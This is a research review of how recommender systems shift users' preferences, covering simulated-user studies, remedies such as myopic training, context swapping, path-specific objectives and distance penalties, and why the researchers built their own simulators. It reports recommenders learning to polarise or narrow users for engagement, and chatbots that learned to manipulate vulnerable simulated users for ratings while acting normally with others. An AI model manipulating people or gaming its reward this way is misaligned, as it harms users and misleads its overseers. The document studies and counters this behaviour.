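A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such "meta-preferences" only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions assign values to changes from one cognitive state to another. They cite earlier work by George (2001) and by Franklin and colleagues (2022).

This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. While she is on the couch, Diana may dislike the nudge but still want to become someone who exercises, whereas Bob, before his conversion, doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. It wouldn't settle every case, because a system that changes what people want may also change what they want to want. Bob may be glad of the change once it has happened, so designers would still have to decide whether to ask him before or after.

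The simulated users in the 2022 study already have something like preferences about their preferences, since they choose what to want next. At the start, a user who expects an evenly mixed feed would much rather move to 80° than to 270°. The long-horizon recommender therefore shifts her preferences in a way she initially didn't want, using narrow slates that hide how varied the site's content is. Carroll and colleagues could have used the rule that governs her choices to calculate which changes she would have accepted if she had known what was available. That measure would be closer to the ordinary meaning of manipulation than distance from a random feed is.

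## Does removing or penalising the incentive stop the shift?

To discourage a recommender from shifting its users' preferences, designers can train it so that the shift does not raise its score, or they can lower its score when the shift happens. Researchers have tried both on simulated users, and some of the shift always remained.

### Shortening the horizon

Myopic training is the simplest way to remove the incentive to shift preferences, because a recommender trained only on the next response is not rewarded for shifts that improve later responses. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study, myopic training roughly halved how far users moved from their initial preferences.

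A short horizon can also cause changes that planning ahead would prevent. Suppose a reader clicks on 60% of clickbait and 50% of ordinary news, but each clickbait article she is shown makes her ten percentage points less likely to click on anything afterwards. Clickbait is always more likely to get the next click, so a myopic recommender keeps showing it and gets 2.0 expected clicks over five steps. A long-horizon recommender would show her ordinary news and get 2.5.

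Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the horizon as a helpful but imperfect tool. They show that, under weak conditions, rewarding a system for what people want at each moment always creates an incentive to influence them if the horizon is long enough. But shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest keeping the benefits of planning without applying it to engagement. Several models would choose each recommendation together, each representing a different group, such as users, content makers, or society at large. Every model except the users' one could plan ahead. They didn't test the idea, and a model planning ahead for video makers could also have an incentive to change viewers' tastes, because video makers do better when more people like their videos.

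### Moving recommenders between audiences

Myopic training can fail when an outer procedure such as population-based training (PBT) favours recommenders that have made their audiences easier to predict. To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which trains several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of PBT, no learner returns to a copy before PBT next ranks the learners, so another learner gets the benefit of whatever it did there.

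In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, a cooperator normally receives the later benefit of its own cooperation. With swapping, the next learner in that copy of the environment receives it instead, so the cooperator ranks lower and PBT tends to replace it.

Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests almost back to the level of ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The exception was small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and a round of PBT after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

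Krueger and colleagues don't explain this exception, but relatedness may be the cause. If the learners all move along by one place, each learner always follows the same neighbour. In a small population, PBT may soon turn both into copies of the same learner, so a cooperator would often follow another cooperator and benefit from its cooperation.

On the news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under PBT, because the copies did not stay alike. The rotation was long enough, since there were 20 copies and PBT acted every ten steps. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder.

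In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy of the environment stores only the last move, and defecting brings the higher immediate reward whatever that move was. But a news audience is changed by every article it sees. All 20 audiences start the same, but after a few hundred visits the same type of user may prefer politics in one copy and football in another. The recommender receives the visitor's type but no information about which copy it is in, so it can't predict correctly in both.

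This explains why learning suffers, but not why the shift continues. One reason is that each recommender returns to the same audience every 20 steps, and interests change slowly enough that some of its earlier influence remains. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* makes this point and concludes that context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

Another possible reason is that much of the extra shift under PBT came from faster learning rather than from the incentive. If so, removing the advantage of an easier audience would have made little difference.

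### Scoring recommendations as if preferences had not responded

*Path-Specific Objectives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt) leaves the recommender in place and changes how its actions are scored. The paper divides the world into a delicate part, such as a person's preferences, and a robust part that is safe to influence.

A delicate part is easy to harm on purpose and hard to write a reward for. The reward may be hard to write because ranking people's political views would be unethical, for example, or because designers don't trust themselves to describe the ranking they want. In other cases the ranking is clear, but the system could disable the rule that enforces it, or the law forbids the influence, such as deliberately moving a market price.

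An ordinary learner rates an action *a* by

E[U(*a*, Zₐ)]

where U is the total reward and Zₐ is the course that the delicate part of the world takes after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

E[U(*a*, Z₀)]

where Z₀ is the course it would have taken after some default action. The action keeps its other effects, but the score treats preferences as if they had followed the default course.

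In the earlier example, a reader comes to like sensational news by seeing it. An ordinary long-horizon recommender shows her sensational articles because they get 6.9 clicks over ten steps, compared with 5.0 for dry ones. If the recommender instead scores articles using her starting tastes, the sensational ones score only 3.0, so it shows her dry ones.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default course:

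- **Fixed state.** Preferences stay as they are.
- **State baseline.** Preferences follow an assumed rule for how they would change on their own.
- **Policy baseline.** Preferences change as they would under some other recommender that the designers trust.

They illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short path. When the score treats the person's position as fixed, the short path counts as blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long path.

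The agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. If a random move happens to knock the person into the river, the agent then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues say this flexibility is often what designers want. But if a recommender happened to turn somebody into a conspiracy theorist, it would go on to show that person more conspiracy theories.

The method is therefore safe only if unplanned influence rarely does harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when they hear arguments from many sides.

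They also describe how stability could fail. Suppose the articles that most interest someone, given her present views, would also radicalise her. A recommender with no incentive to change her would still radicalise her just by showing her those articles. One such case proves that a system is unstable, but proving that a system is stable remains an open problem.

### Where would the default course come from?

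In a simulation, the program can calculate what a user would have wanted under the default. Experiments with real users generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers need further assumptions.

To remove the incentive, Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how the predictions could bring the incentive back. A model trained on past sessions to predict clicks may also learn how past recommendations changed people. If viewers who saw conspiracy videos went on to click more, for example, the model may predict more clicks after such videos, and the recommender can raise its score by showing them.

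Kenton and colleagues ask whether the recommender would learn a different policy if people reacted differently to its recommendations. It would, so they say the system could be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the original causal diagram suggested it was safe. Their test resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering.

*Discovering Agents*, which Farquhar and Everitt helped write, says that Everitt and colleagues probably had a safer procedure in mind, which *Path-Specific Objectives* describes in more detail. But the diagram looks the same for both procedures, so it can't show which one a company has used.

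### The news site again

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a modified version of Krueger and colleagues' news site, using 100 random seeds instead of 20 and running each for 2,000 steps. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, assuming that a site shouldn't try to influence people's tastes but may earn their loyalty through good service.

Some of the rules are also different. On the original site, a visitor chooses among ten types of article and the recommender tries to predict the choice. In the new version, she clicks on the article she gets with a probability equal to her interest in it, and only clicks build loyalty. The site also makes ten recommendations per step instead of one, which speeds up the computation.

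The new click rule avoids the accuracy problem in the original equations. A user interested in only one topic now clicks on it every time, instead of 23% of the time, while a user equally interested in all ten topics clicks on any of them 32% of the time. The recommender can therefore gain many more clicks by narrowing users' interests.

The path-specific objective changes only the score PBT uses to rank the recommenders. Between rounds, each network still learns from real clicks. The fixed-state version ranks recommenders by how well they would do if users still had their original interests. The policy baseline uses the interests users would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumes that each user type's preference for its favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

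All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training, with about the same accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty drifted as much as before, as intended, and each version added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping reduced the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and their users' interests ended up drifting more.

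This is better evidence that PBT exploits the incentive than the original experiment provided. The groups differ only in whether changed interests count towards the ranking, and a difference in accuracy can't easily explain the result.

Another possible explanation is that a recommender may become worse at serving its users' original interests after changing them a lot, because it learns from their changed clicks. The fixed-state ranking would then favour recommenders that keep people's interests where they started, which goes further than removing the incentive to change them.

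The remedy also does nothing to stop a site from losing its less predictable readers, one of Krueger and colleagues' two concerns, because it treats loyalty as robust.

### Drift without any incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also included a recommender that picks articles at random. It learns nothing and has no incentive, yet its users' interests drifted too. Users on this site always become more interested in whatever they see, so every recommender changes their interests.

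The change can go in different directions, though. If the site shows nothing but politics to a type of user interested only in politics, the user's interests can't change, because the program rescales them to the same total length after every visit. If the site shows that user 500 random articles instead, the user's interest in politics falls from 1 to about 0.92, and interest in each of the other nine topics rises from 0 to about 0.13.

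The opposite happens to a user type that is equally interested in everything. Random articles leave it almost unchanged, while a long run of politics narrows its interests. The cosine distance that Farquhar and colleagues measured increases whether interests become broader or narrower, so it doesn't show whether a user has discovered new topics or lost interest in old ones.

Accuracy generally adds to the drift on this site, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows the same topic to the same people. A path-specific objective can remove only the drift that the incentive adds. It leaves the drift that comes from accuracy and any drift that a random feed would have caused.

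The same remedy should work much better on Kasirzadeh and Evans's readers, who change only when they see an article from the opposing side. If the score holds the strong-left reader's opinions fixed, a right-wing article gets 0.1 expected clicks, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing one, and adds nothing to later clicks. The recommender might show her a few right-wing articles before it has learned which side she is on, but polarising her for a quarter of the session would no longer raise its score, so her opinions would stay close to where they began.

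Removing the incentive can stop most of the shift only if ordinary, accurate recommendations don't themselves change people's preferences.

### Penalising the distance

Carroll and colleagues kept engagement in the objective and added a penalty for moving users away from both baselines, initial preferences and natural preference shift. The recommender maximises

engagement − ν₁D₁ − ν₂D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the distances from the two baselines and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on them.

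Since each distance is engagement minus the score by that baseline, weights of 1/3 turn the objective into the average of three scores: engagement by the user's actual preferences, by her initial preferences and by her natural-shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight in their experiments, with these results:

| | Myopic | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalised |
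|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by actual preferences | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Engagement, by initial preferences | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Engagement, by natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total, as published | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's total from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this total, so the increase mostly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that users were better off, but plots show that their preferences stayed closer to both baselines.

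The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company might disagree, especially since the ordinary myopic recommender gets 5.71 without any penalty.

A company could also choose a smaller penalty. If each point of distance lowered the score by 0.13 points instead of a third of a point, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender would score higher than the penalised one in the table, even though it shifts users' preferences more. A recommender trained with that smaller weight might be a compromise between the two. The method makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide how much engagement to give up.

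### The penalty doesn't hold preferences still

Users' preferences still changed under the penalised long-horizon recommender. The items they picked scored 6.21 by their initial preferences and 5.28 by their preferences at the time, and these scores would be equal if preferences had never changed. Some change was unavoidable, because these simulated users choose their next preference partly at random.

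Surprisingly, the first figure is higher than the second. On average, users picked items that would have suited their initial preferences better than they suited their current ones. The recommender may have kept offering content close to users' initial preferences after those preferences had changed. Because the first figure is higher, the distance from initial preferences is negative (−0.93), and subtracting it raises the score instead of lowering it.

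A path-specific objective is meant to give the recommender no reason to push preferences in any direction. A penalty, however, can replace an incentive to change users with an incentive to stop them changing, since users who stay close to the baselines will choose items that score well by the baselines' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues call this danger "reward lock-in" in their 2024 paper. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, wants at the outset and then trains to maximise his satisfaction by that fixed standard. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The natural-shift term in the 2022 objective offers some protection because it lets the standard change over time, but only as a random feed would change it.

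Planning ahead helped once the objective included a penalty. The penalised myopic recommender reached a total of only 12.90, because it ignored how a slate would affect the user's later preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary. Its engagement was higher than the penalised long-horizon recommender's, but it left users much further from both baselines.

### Training the penalty on a model of the user

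Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalised long-horizon recommender entirely on the user model they had learned from logs, as a company would have to. At each step of this training, the program does the following:

1. It uses the model to simulate the user's choice from the slate.
2. It estimates her initial preferences from her simulated history.
3. It estimates what she would want by now if a random recommender had picked her slates.
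4. It values the chosen item by her current preferences and by both baselines.

On the ground-truth users, the penalised recommender reached a total of 15.52, almost as high as the 16.05 from training on those users directly. Its engagement was 5.48. An unpenalised recommender trained on the same model reached a total of only 3.36.

This result is encouraging because it suggests that a user model can be accurate enough to train a recommender to avoid large shifts even if it can't predict those shifts well. The model estimated the penalised recommender's total at 15.15, close to the true 15.52, but the unpenalised one's at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A penalised recommender tends to stay where the model is reliable. The experiment also used the true choice model, which no company would have.

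### Asking people what they want to want

The penalty still needs a standard for acceptable change, and both of Carroll and colleagues' baselines are crude. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests asking users directly. For instance, Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. Someone who wanted to spend less time there could then count as badly served even if she clicked more than ever.

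This proposal is untested. To test it on simulated users, researchers would have to add a rule for how users form and report such wishes and how much recommendations can change them.

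## Why did these studies build their own users instead of using a standard simulator?

Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Carroll and colleagues each wrote their own simulated users. By 2021, several general platforms could simulate a recommender and its users, including RecoGym, Virtual Taobao, RecSim and RecSim NG. None of the three groups used one or explained why not, but comparing what the studies needed with what the platforms offered suggests some likely reasons.

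### What the researchers say about their choices

Krueger and colleagues based their news site on an existing theoretical problem rather than existing software. Shah, Blanchet and Johari had studied recommenders that change the mix of their visitors. Krueger and colleagues added information about each visitor's type to separate changes in who visits from changes in what each type likes. They don't mention any of the simulation platforms.

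Timing may explain why they didn't use RecSim, which came out in September 2019. They had presented their first results on hidden incentives that May, and a web page they cite on polarisation has an access date of 20 January 2019. So they were probably working on news recommendation before RecSim's release, although one access date is weak evidence.

Timing can't explain why the other two studies built their own users, because both first appeared in September 2021, two years after RecSim and six months after the full description of RecSim NG.

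Kasirzadeh and Evans say their main goal was to build an environment where they could test for user tampering, not to simulate polarisation in detail. They don't mention the platforms either.

Carroll and colleagues knew about standard simulators. They cite RecSim as an example of simulation with hand-written users and Virtual Taobao as an example of simulating behaviour with a model learned from data. They present their own learned model as an improvement on hand-written users, but they still needed ground-truth users to test it on. They don't discuss taking those users from an existing simulation platform.

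The researchers based their choice model on an earlier study that ran its experiments on RecSim, and they trained their recommenders with RLlib, a standard software library. They give practical reasons for keeping the problem small. Preferences on a circle are easy to plot, starting all users near 130° makes the results easier to interpret, and having only six slates makes training easier. Each recommender took less than half an hour to train on a laptop.

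### RecoGym and Virtual Taobao

RecoGym, released in 2018, simulates people who browse on their own and occasionally see a product recommendation or an advertisement, and researchers can adjust how these people respond. But Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *RECSIM* that RecoGym doesn't let interaction with the recommender change a user's state. A recommender can learn a user's preferences but can't change them, so there is no preference shift to study.

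Virtual Taobao, also from 2018, uses neural networks trained to generate virtual customers who behave like real ones on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, so that a recommender trained on them would also work on the real site.

This realism makes the platform less useful for studying preference shift. Virtual customers may respond to recommendations much as real ones do, but they have no written rule for how their tastes change. An experimenter can't look up a customer's true preference or hold it fixed. The recommendations are also hard to interpret. According to *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Virtual Taobao, unlike RecSim, does not represent items concretely. An experimenter would therefore have trouble working out which products had changed a customer's tastes.

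### RecSim leaves the users to the researcher

RecSim is a set of parts for building simulations. Each user has features that the recommender can observe, such as demographics, and hidden ones, such as interests and satisfaction. At each step, the recommender receives the observable features and the available documents and returns a slate of documents. A choice model then uses both kinds of features to determine the user's response, and a transition model updates the user's state.

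Researchers write the transition model themselves. It can be as complicated as they like, or "vacuous", so that the user never changes.

Ie and colleagues wanted other researchers to use RecSim to write new environments, each reflecting a particular aspect of how people behave. They didn't aim for realistic users or expect companies to deploy recommenders trained on it. RecSim comes with a few example environments, but they advise against using these as benchmarks except for the specific effects they illustrate.

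The safety researchers had no standard set of users to adopt. With RecSim, they would still have had to write their own preference dynamics and choice models, or borrow an example designed for another question. RecSim would have handled passing slates and responses back and forth, keeping logs and plotting results, but that saves little work when the whole simulation has five readers and one rule for changing them.

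The platform wouldn't have made their users more realistic either. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises RecSim's models of users and items as too simple. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) makes the same criticism of RecoGym, RecSim and RecSim NG.

### Changing users on Google's platforms

RecSim's examples do include users who change. One study on the platform used an environment in which people's interests shift as they see documents on different topics. In one rule that Ie and colleagues suggest, interest in a topic runs from −1 to 1, and reading a document on that topic shifts it by

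y × |interest| × (1 − |interest|)

where y is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed. If y is 0.3, somebody with an interest of 0.5 moves by 0.075. Somebody with no interest either way doesn't move at all, and neither does somebody at either extreme.

Some topics in this environment have better documents on average than others. Users may start out interested in the worse topics, but a recommender can shift their interests towards the better ones if it learns which topics are worth more in the long run. Long-horizon training produced significantly more engagement than myopic training.

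Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, used a similar example to demonstrate the successor to RecSim. One of their rules for a user's interests is

new interest = old interest + λ × quality × (item − old interest) + random noise

where λ is the user's sensitivity. A good item that she consumes draws her interest towards it, while a bad one, with negative quality, pushes it away. In one dimension, suppose her interest is at 0.2, the item is at 1, its quality is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. Ignoring the noise, her interest moves to 0.24. After 14 such items it is at about 0.6, halfway to the item.

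Better items also get more engagement. A recommender therefore does well in the long run by recommending items from high-quality topics, which gradually shift users' interests towards those topics. This lowers engagement at first if users don't yet like what they are shown.

That is essentially what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. But Mladenov and colleagues describe it as an interesting trade-off for a learning algorithm, and the 2019 study counts the extra engagement as a success. The verdicts differ mostly because of the word "quality". In the program, quality is a number that affects how much people engage with an item and how their interests move, so a brilliant documentary and an addictive game could have the same quality.

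However, the higher engagement in the 2019 study doesn't show that the recommender learned to exploit changes in taste. Its users had a limited amount of time, and good documents used it up more slowly. Suppose a user has 60 minutes and each video takes five, but every video she enjoys extends her session by a minute. She will then watch 15 good videos instead of 12 bad ones. A long-horizon recommender could therefore increase engagement by favoring good videos even if her tastes never changed. Separating the two effects would require retraining the recommender on users with fixed interests, which RecSim allows.

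Another RecSim example involves changes in satisfaction instead of taste. Documents range from "chocolate", which gets a lot of engagement right away, to "kale", which gets less but tends to make users more satisfied. *FedSlate* (2024), which reuses this example, models satisfaction as an S-shaped function of how much kale a user has had on balance. The recommender can't observe users' satisfaction, so it has to infer from their behaviour that recommending too much chocolate is reducing engagement.

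Here the long-horizon recommender has a reason to treat users better than a myopic one would, at least if satisfaction is good for them. But the users never come to prefer kale, so this example couldn't show whether a recommender would change what people want.

Ie and colleagues made satisfaction change slowly in this environment because they had evidence from real advertising and video services that such effects take months to appear. The slow change made it difficult for recommenders to learn. They did much better when they had to repeat each kind of recommendation for several steps, so that its effect had time to build up. They then performed almost as well as recommenders that could observe satisfaction directly.

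### Could the platforms have done the job?

The three studies needed more than users who change. This is how RecSim and RecSim NG compare with their main requirements:

| Requirement | RecSim | RecSim NG |
|---|---|---|
| A short preference rule of the researchers' own | Yes | Yes |
| True preferences that only the experimenter can read | Yes | Yes |
| A switch for the effect of recommendations on preferences | Yes, with a fixed user state | Yes, with λ at 0 |
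| An audience whose make-up depends on past recommendations | No | Yes, with custom code |
| Exact estimates of preferences from choices | Only with custom code | Planned for small problems |

Kasirzadeh and Evans could have used RecSim fairly easily. It already had a table-based version of Q-learning and a component that counts how often the recommender has shown each topic and how often the user has clicked on it. With the three sources as topics, these are the six counts they used as their state. They would have had to write the five readers and the polarisation rule. RecSim's equations let a user's next state depend on the whole slate as well as her choice, so an article could affect her even if she didn't click on it.

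Ie and colleagues had tried this combination of table and click counts on users with fixed, hidden interests. In the version where interests mattered most, users clicked on 20% of its recommendations, compared with 15% of random ones and 25% of those from a simple rule that favours topics with high click rates and topics it has rarely tried. A table can therefore fall well short of the best policy even in a small simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose Q-learning with a table for its theoretical guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the problem and on enough training, so no simulation platform could have provided it.

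Using RecSim might have prompted them to run the comparison missing from their study, in which articles have no effect on opinions, because the platform is designed to allow fixed users. The comparison would have been just as easy to run in their own program. Mladenov and colleagues also list two experiments that RecSim NG makes easy: varying how fast interests change, from not at all to very rapidly, and comparing myopic recommenders with long-horizon ones. Together these would come close to a full test for user tampering.

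RecSim would have suited Krueger and colleagues badly even if it had come out earlier, because it simulates one user at a time and assumes that what happens to one doesn't affect the others. On the news site, each visit affects who comes next and what they like. RecSim NG can model such effects. In one demonstration, Mladenov and colleagues simulated 2,000 users and 80 content providers, who made more items when people consumed more of their work. A recommender that gave struggling providers some extra exposure increased users' total benefit by 23% over a myopic one, because it kept a wider range of content available. But the first short paper on RecSim NG appeared only in 2020, the same year as the news site.

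Carroll and colleagues had the most unusual requirement, because they needed exact inference as a benchmark for their learned model. This was possible because each user had one of only 36 preferences, and the user's expectations depended only on the latest slate. The program could update its estimates with a table of 36 × 36 = 1,296 probabilities for each slate. The main RecSim NG example gives each user 20 continuous interests. Even if each interest had only ten levels, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

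RecSim NG's planned library included small sets of states and exact calculations for them, so the circle could probably have run on it. In a similar test, Mladenov and colleagues generated choices from one set of simulated users, fitted a second model to those choices, and recovered the original settings. Their second model started with the correct equations and only had to estimate the numbers in them, whereas Carroll and colleagues' network also had to learn how preferences change.

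Even with a standard simulator, the circle simulation would have needed a lot of custom code, because its slates are mixtures of content rather than lists of documents and its users compare every preference they could adopt next. A study that runs on a laptop would also gain little from a platform built for large simulations on specialised hardware.

RecoGym and Virtual Taobao were unsuitable, and RecSim came out too late for the news site. In 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans could have used a standard simulator, and so could Carroll and colleagues. But it would have saved them little work, which is probably why they didn't.

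*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) also argues that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, but that users designed for a particular test can reveal how a recommender behaves in extreme cases. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) says that platforms such as RecSim are mainly for improving and comparing learning algorithms, and are typically not ideal for studying what emerges in a large and varied population.

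### What the separate simulators cost

Most simulation studies of recommenders have used one-off programs. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a shared tool for studying the social effects of recommenders, argues that this wastes effort and makes errors more likely as the programs become more complex.

The three safety studies give some support to the worry about errors. Each has an inconsistency: the news site's impossible accuracies, the two different caps on click probabilities, and the printed rule for changing preferences on the circle, which doesn't match its description. These may all be mistakes in the write-up rather than the code, and a platform wouldn't prevent write-up mistakes. But if the studies had used a shared, tested set of users, readers could have checked the rules in one place.

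Kasirzadeh and Evans published their simulation code and a trained recommender online, so others can rerun the simulation without reconstructing it from the paper.

A larger drawback is that nobody can compare the studies' results directly. An angle of 60° on Carroll and colleagues' circle has no equivalent among readers described by three click probabilities. The remedies are hard to compare for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives and context swapping on the same modified news site, but the penalty for shifting preferences has been tried only on the circle, so it is unclear whether it would do better or worse than a path-specific objective on the same users.

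RecSim's examples have been easier to reuse. *FEBR* (2021), a method for recommending beneficial content, uses RecSim's example of users with changing interests and refers to the original paper for the details. *FedSlate* does much the same with RecSim's chocolate and kale example. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues changed the news site's click rule before using it, and Sparr wrote new simulated readers instead of reusing Kasirzadeh and Evans's.

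Building their own users also left the safety researchers open to the objection that they had designed those users to be manipulable. That objection would be much weaker if a recommender had learned to manipulate RecSim's users, which researchers at Google had written to show the benefits of planning ahead.

Ie and colleagues hoped that companies would use simplified user models to share what they had observed about their customers without releasing private data. Ie and colleagues also planned to fit such models to logs from real services. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues later built user models for YouTube Music that predicted real customers' responses. Outside researchers could learn a lot by testing for preference shift with models like these, if the models also captured how tastes change.

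### Users played by language models

Many newer simulators use a language model as the user. The program gives the model a description of a person and a page of recommendations, and the model chooses what that person would do next. This avoids writing a formula for every choice, and the model can respond to a film's title and description instead of to a position on a circle.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses such agents to evaluate recommenders. In its environment for films, games and books, the agent receives a page of items as text and can click on one to see a longer description. Researchers can plug in any recommender. The ones provided include one that picks items at random, one that picks the most popular items, and several that predict what a person will like from the choices of similar people.

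*PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which bases its simulated users on psychology, comes with a platform called WebSim. For each session, WebSim stores the recent history, the current page and the queued recommendations. It also counts how often each item is shown and clicked.

Neither of these environments stores the user's preferences or has a rule for how recommendations change them, so any such change would have to happen inside the agent. If the agent's prompt includes what it has already seen, earlier recommendations can affect its later choices. But if it stops choosing war films after ten pages of them, it may be imitating someone whose taste has changed, or someone who still loves war films but wants a break. The longer prompt may also have altered its answers for reasons unrelated to the person it is playing.

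Language-model users lack the ground truth that Carroll and colleagues relied on to check their estimates. The experimenter could ask the agent what it now prefers, but the answer would be more generated text, not a reading of the true preference. If designers wrote the user's preferences into the prompt and updated them by an explicit rule, the experimenter could read them again, but the rule would be another assumption, much like those in the older simulations.

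Language-model users do have one advantage over real people: an experimenter can restart the same simulated user with different recommendations. Repeating this many times would show how much the recommendations affect later choices on average. Deleting the agent's memory after every page would roughly turn off that effect, but the agent would also forget which films it had already watched.

Simulating users with a language model would be a problem for some experiments because they need so many responses. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test sessions with their five original readers came to 1.5 million recommendations, not counting training. Looking up a click probability that many times takes almost no computing time, but getting that many responses from a language model would be much slower and more expensive.

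Researchers have also built simulations for a single safety question using language models as the users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. They wrote the scenarios to test whether the chatbots would learn to manipulate people for better ratings, and the chatbots did. When only a small minority of users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots could learn to identify those users and behave normally with everyone else. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's readers, these users could hold a conversation, but the researchers still had to decide which users would be vulnerable and what behaviour those users would reward.

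## Which design choices make the incentive to manipulate visible?

Anyone who writes simulated users decides whether changing them can pay. Five choices had to come together in the three main environments before anyone could watch a recommender exploit its users. The best way to check that a choice matters is to undo it and run the experiment again, which the studies did in some cases but not in others:

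| Design choice | Krueger and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Evans | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations alter preferences | For every user type; no run without this | For partisans, but not for the centrist | For every user; no run without this |
| Some preferences pay better | One-sided interests are easier to predict; a later study stopped them counting | Polarised partisans click more; no run without this | Users near 270° choose more consistently; no run without this |
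| The payoff arrives within the horizon | Recommenders keep their audiences, compared with context swapping, which rotates them | 30 recommendations with γ at 0.999; no run without this | γ at 0.99, compared with γ at 0 |
| The learner can find the payoff | Population-based training (PBT), compared with training without it | A table and three actions; no weaker learner | Six slates and ideal estimates of taste; no weaker learner |
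| The experimenter can read preferences and compare | Measures shifts with and without PBT | Plots recommendations and clicks, not final opinions | Plots preferences under several recommenders |

### Users whom recommendations can't change

The centrist reader is the only user in the three studies whom no recommendation can change. The recommender showed her roughly what she already liked and skipped the polarising phase it used on partisans. We would expect this if the purpose of that phase is to change people.

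The immovable reader works as a control only because her clicks distinguish her from the partisans. If half of the readers with strong-left tastes were also immovable, their early clicks would look just like those of the other half, so the recommender would have to treat both halves alike. At the average polarisation factor, the best plan of opening with right-wing articles and then switching to left-wing ones would then gain about 0.04 clicks per session instead of 2.8.

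The missing run with the polarisation factor at 1 for everybody would be a cleaner test. The equivalent on the news site is to set to zero the rates at which loyalty and interests change. Krueger and colleagues tried several values for these rates but don't discuss zero.

On the circle, the experimenters could make users expect an evenly mixed feed whatever they see. Users' tastes would still drift towards 80°, but no slate could steer them. If the long-horizon recommender still earned more than the myopic one, it would have to be doing so some other way, such as by choosing slates that reveal more about the user.

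### Preferences that all pay the same

None of the three groups ran a simulation in which users' preferences could change but were all equally profitable for the recommender. Such a simulation would show how much of the shift happens because it is profitable and how much is a side effect.

The polarisation factor for partisan readers could vary between 0.95 and 1.05 instead of between 1.01 and 1.10. Opposing articles would still move readers' opinions, but the recommender would gain nothing from them on average. Sparr's simulation is close to this test because its moderates clicked about as often as its extremists. When every click counted equally, the trained recommender shifted beliefs little on average.

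On the circle, some preferences yield more engagement because β, the consistency of users' choices, is higher near 270° than near 80°. If β were 2.5 everywhere and slates were 60° apart, a user whose taste matched the centre of a slate would give about 0.85 points of engagement per step, and one whose taste fell halfway between two slates about 0.84. The incentive to shift tastes would then be about 0.01 per step, compared with 0.15 between the two attractors in the published version (for slates centred on the user's taste). If the long-horizon recommender still gathered everyone in one place, this incentive could hardly explain it.

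*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives part of the answer for the news site. Its remedy let users' interests change but kept those changes from affecting how population-based training (PBT) ranked the recommenders. Users' interests then drifted less.

A similar test for the audience would give every user type the same ten interests in a different order and keep those interests fixed. All ten types would then be equally predictable, and a fully trained recommender would gain nothing by losing any of them. If the audience still shifted faster with PBT, the likely cause would be faster learning.

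### A payoff that comes too late, or that the learner can't find

Only Carroll and colleagues compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one (γ = 0). Users moved in the same direction with the myopic recommender, but much less, so the long horizon accounts for much, but not all, of the shift on the circle.

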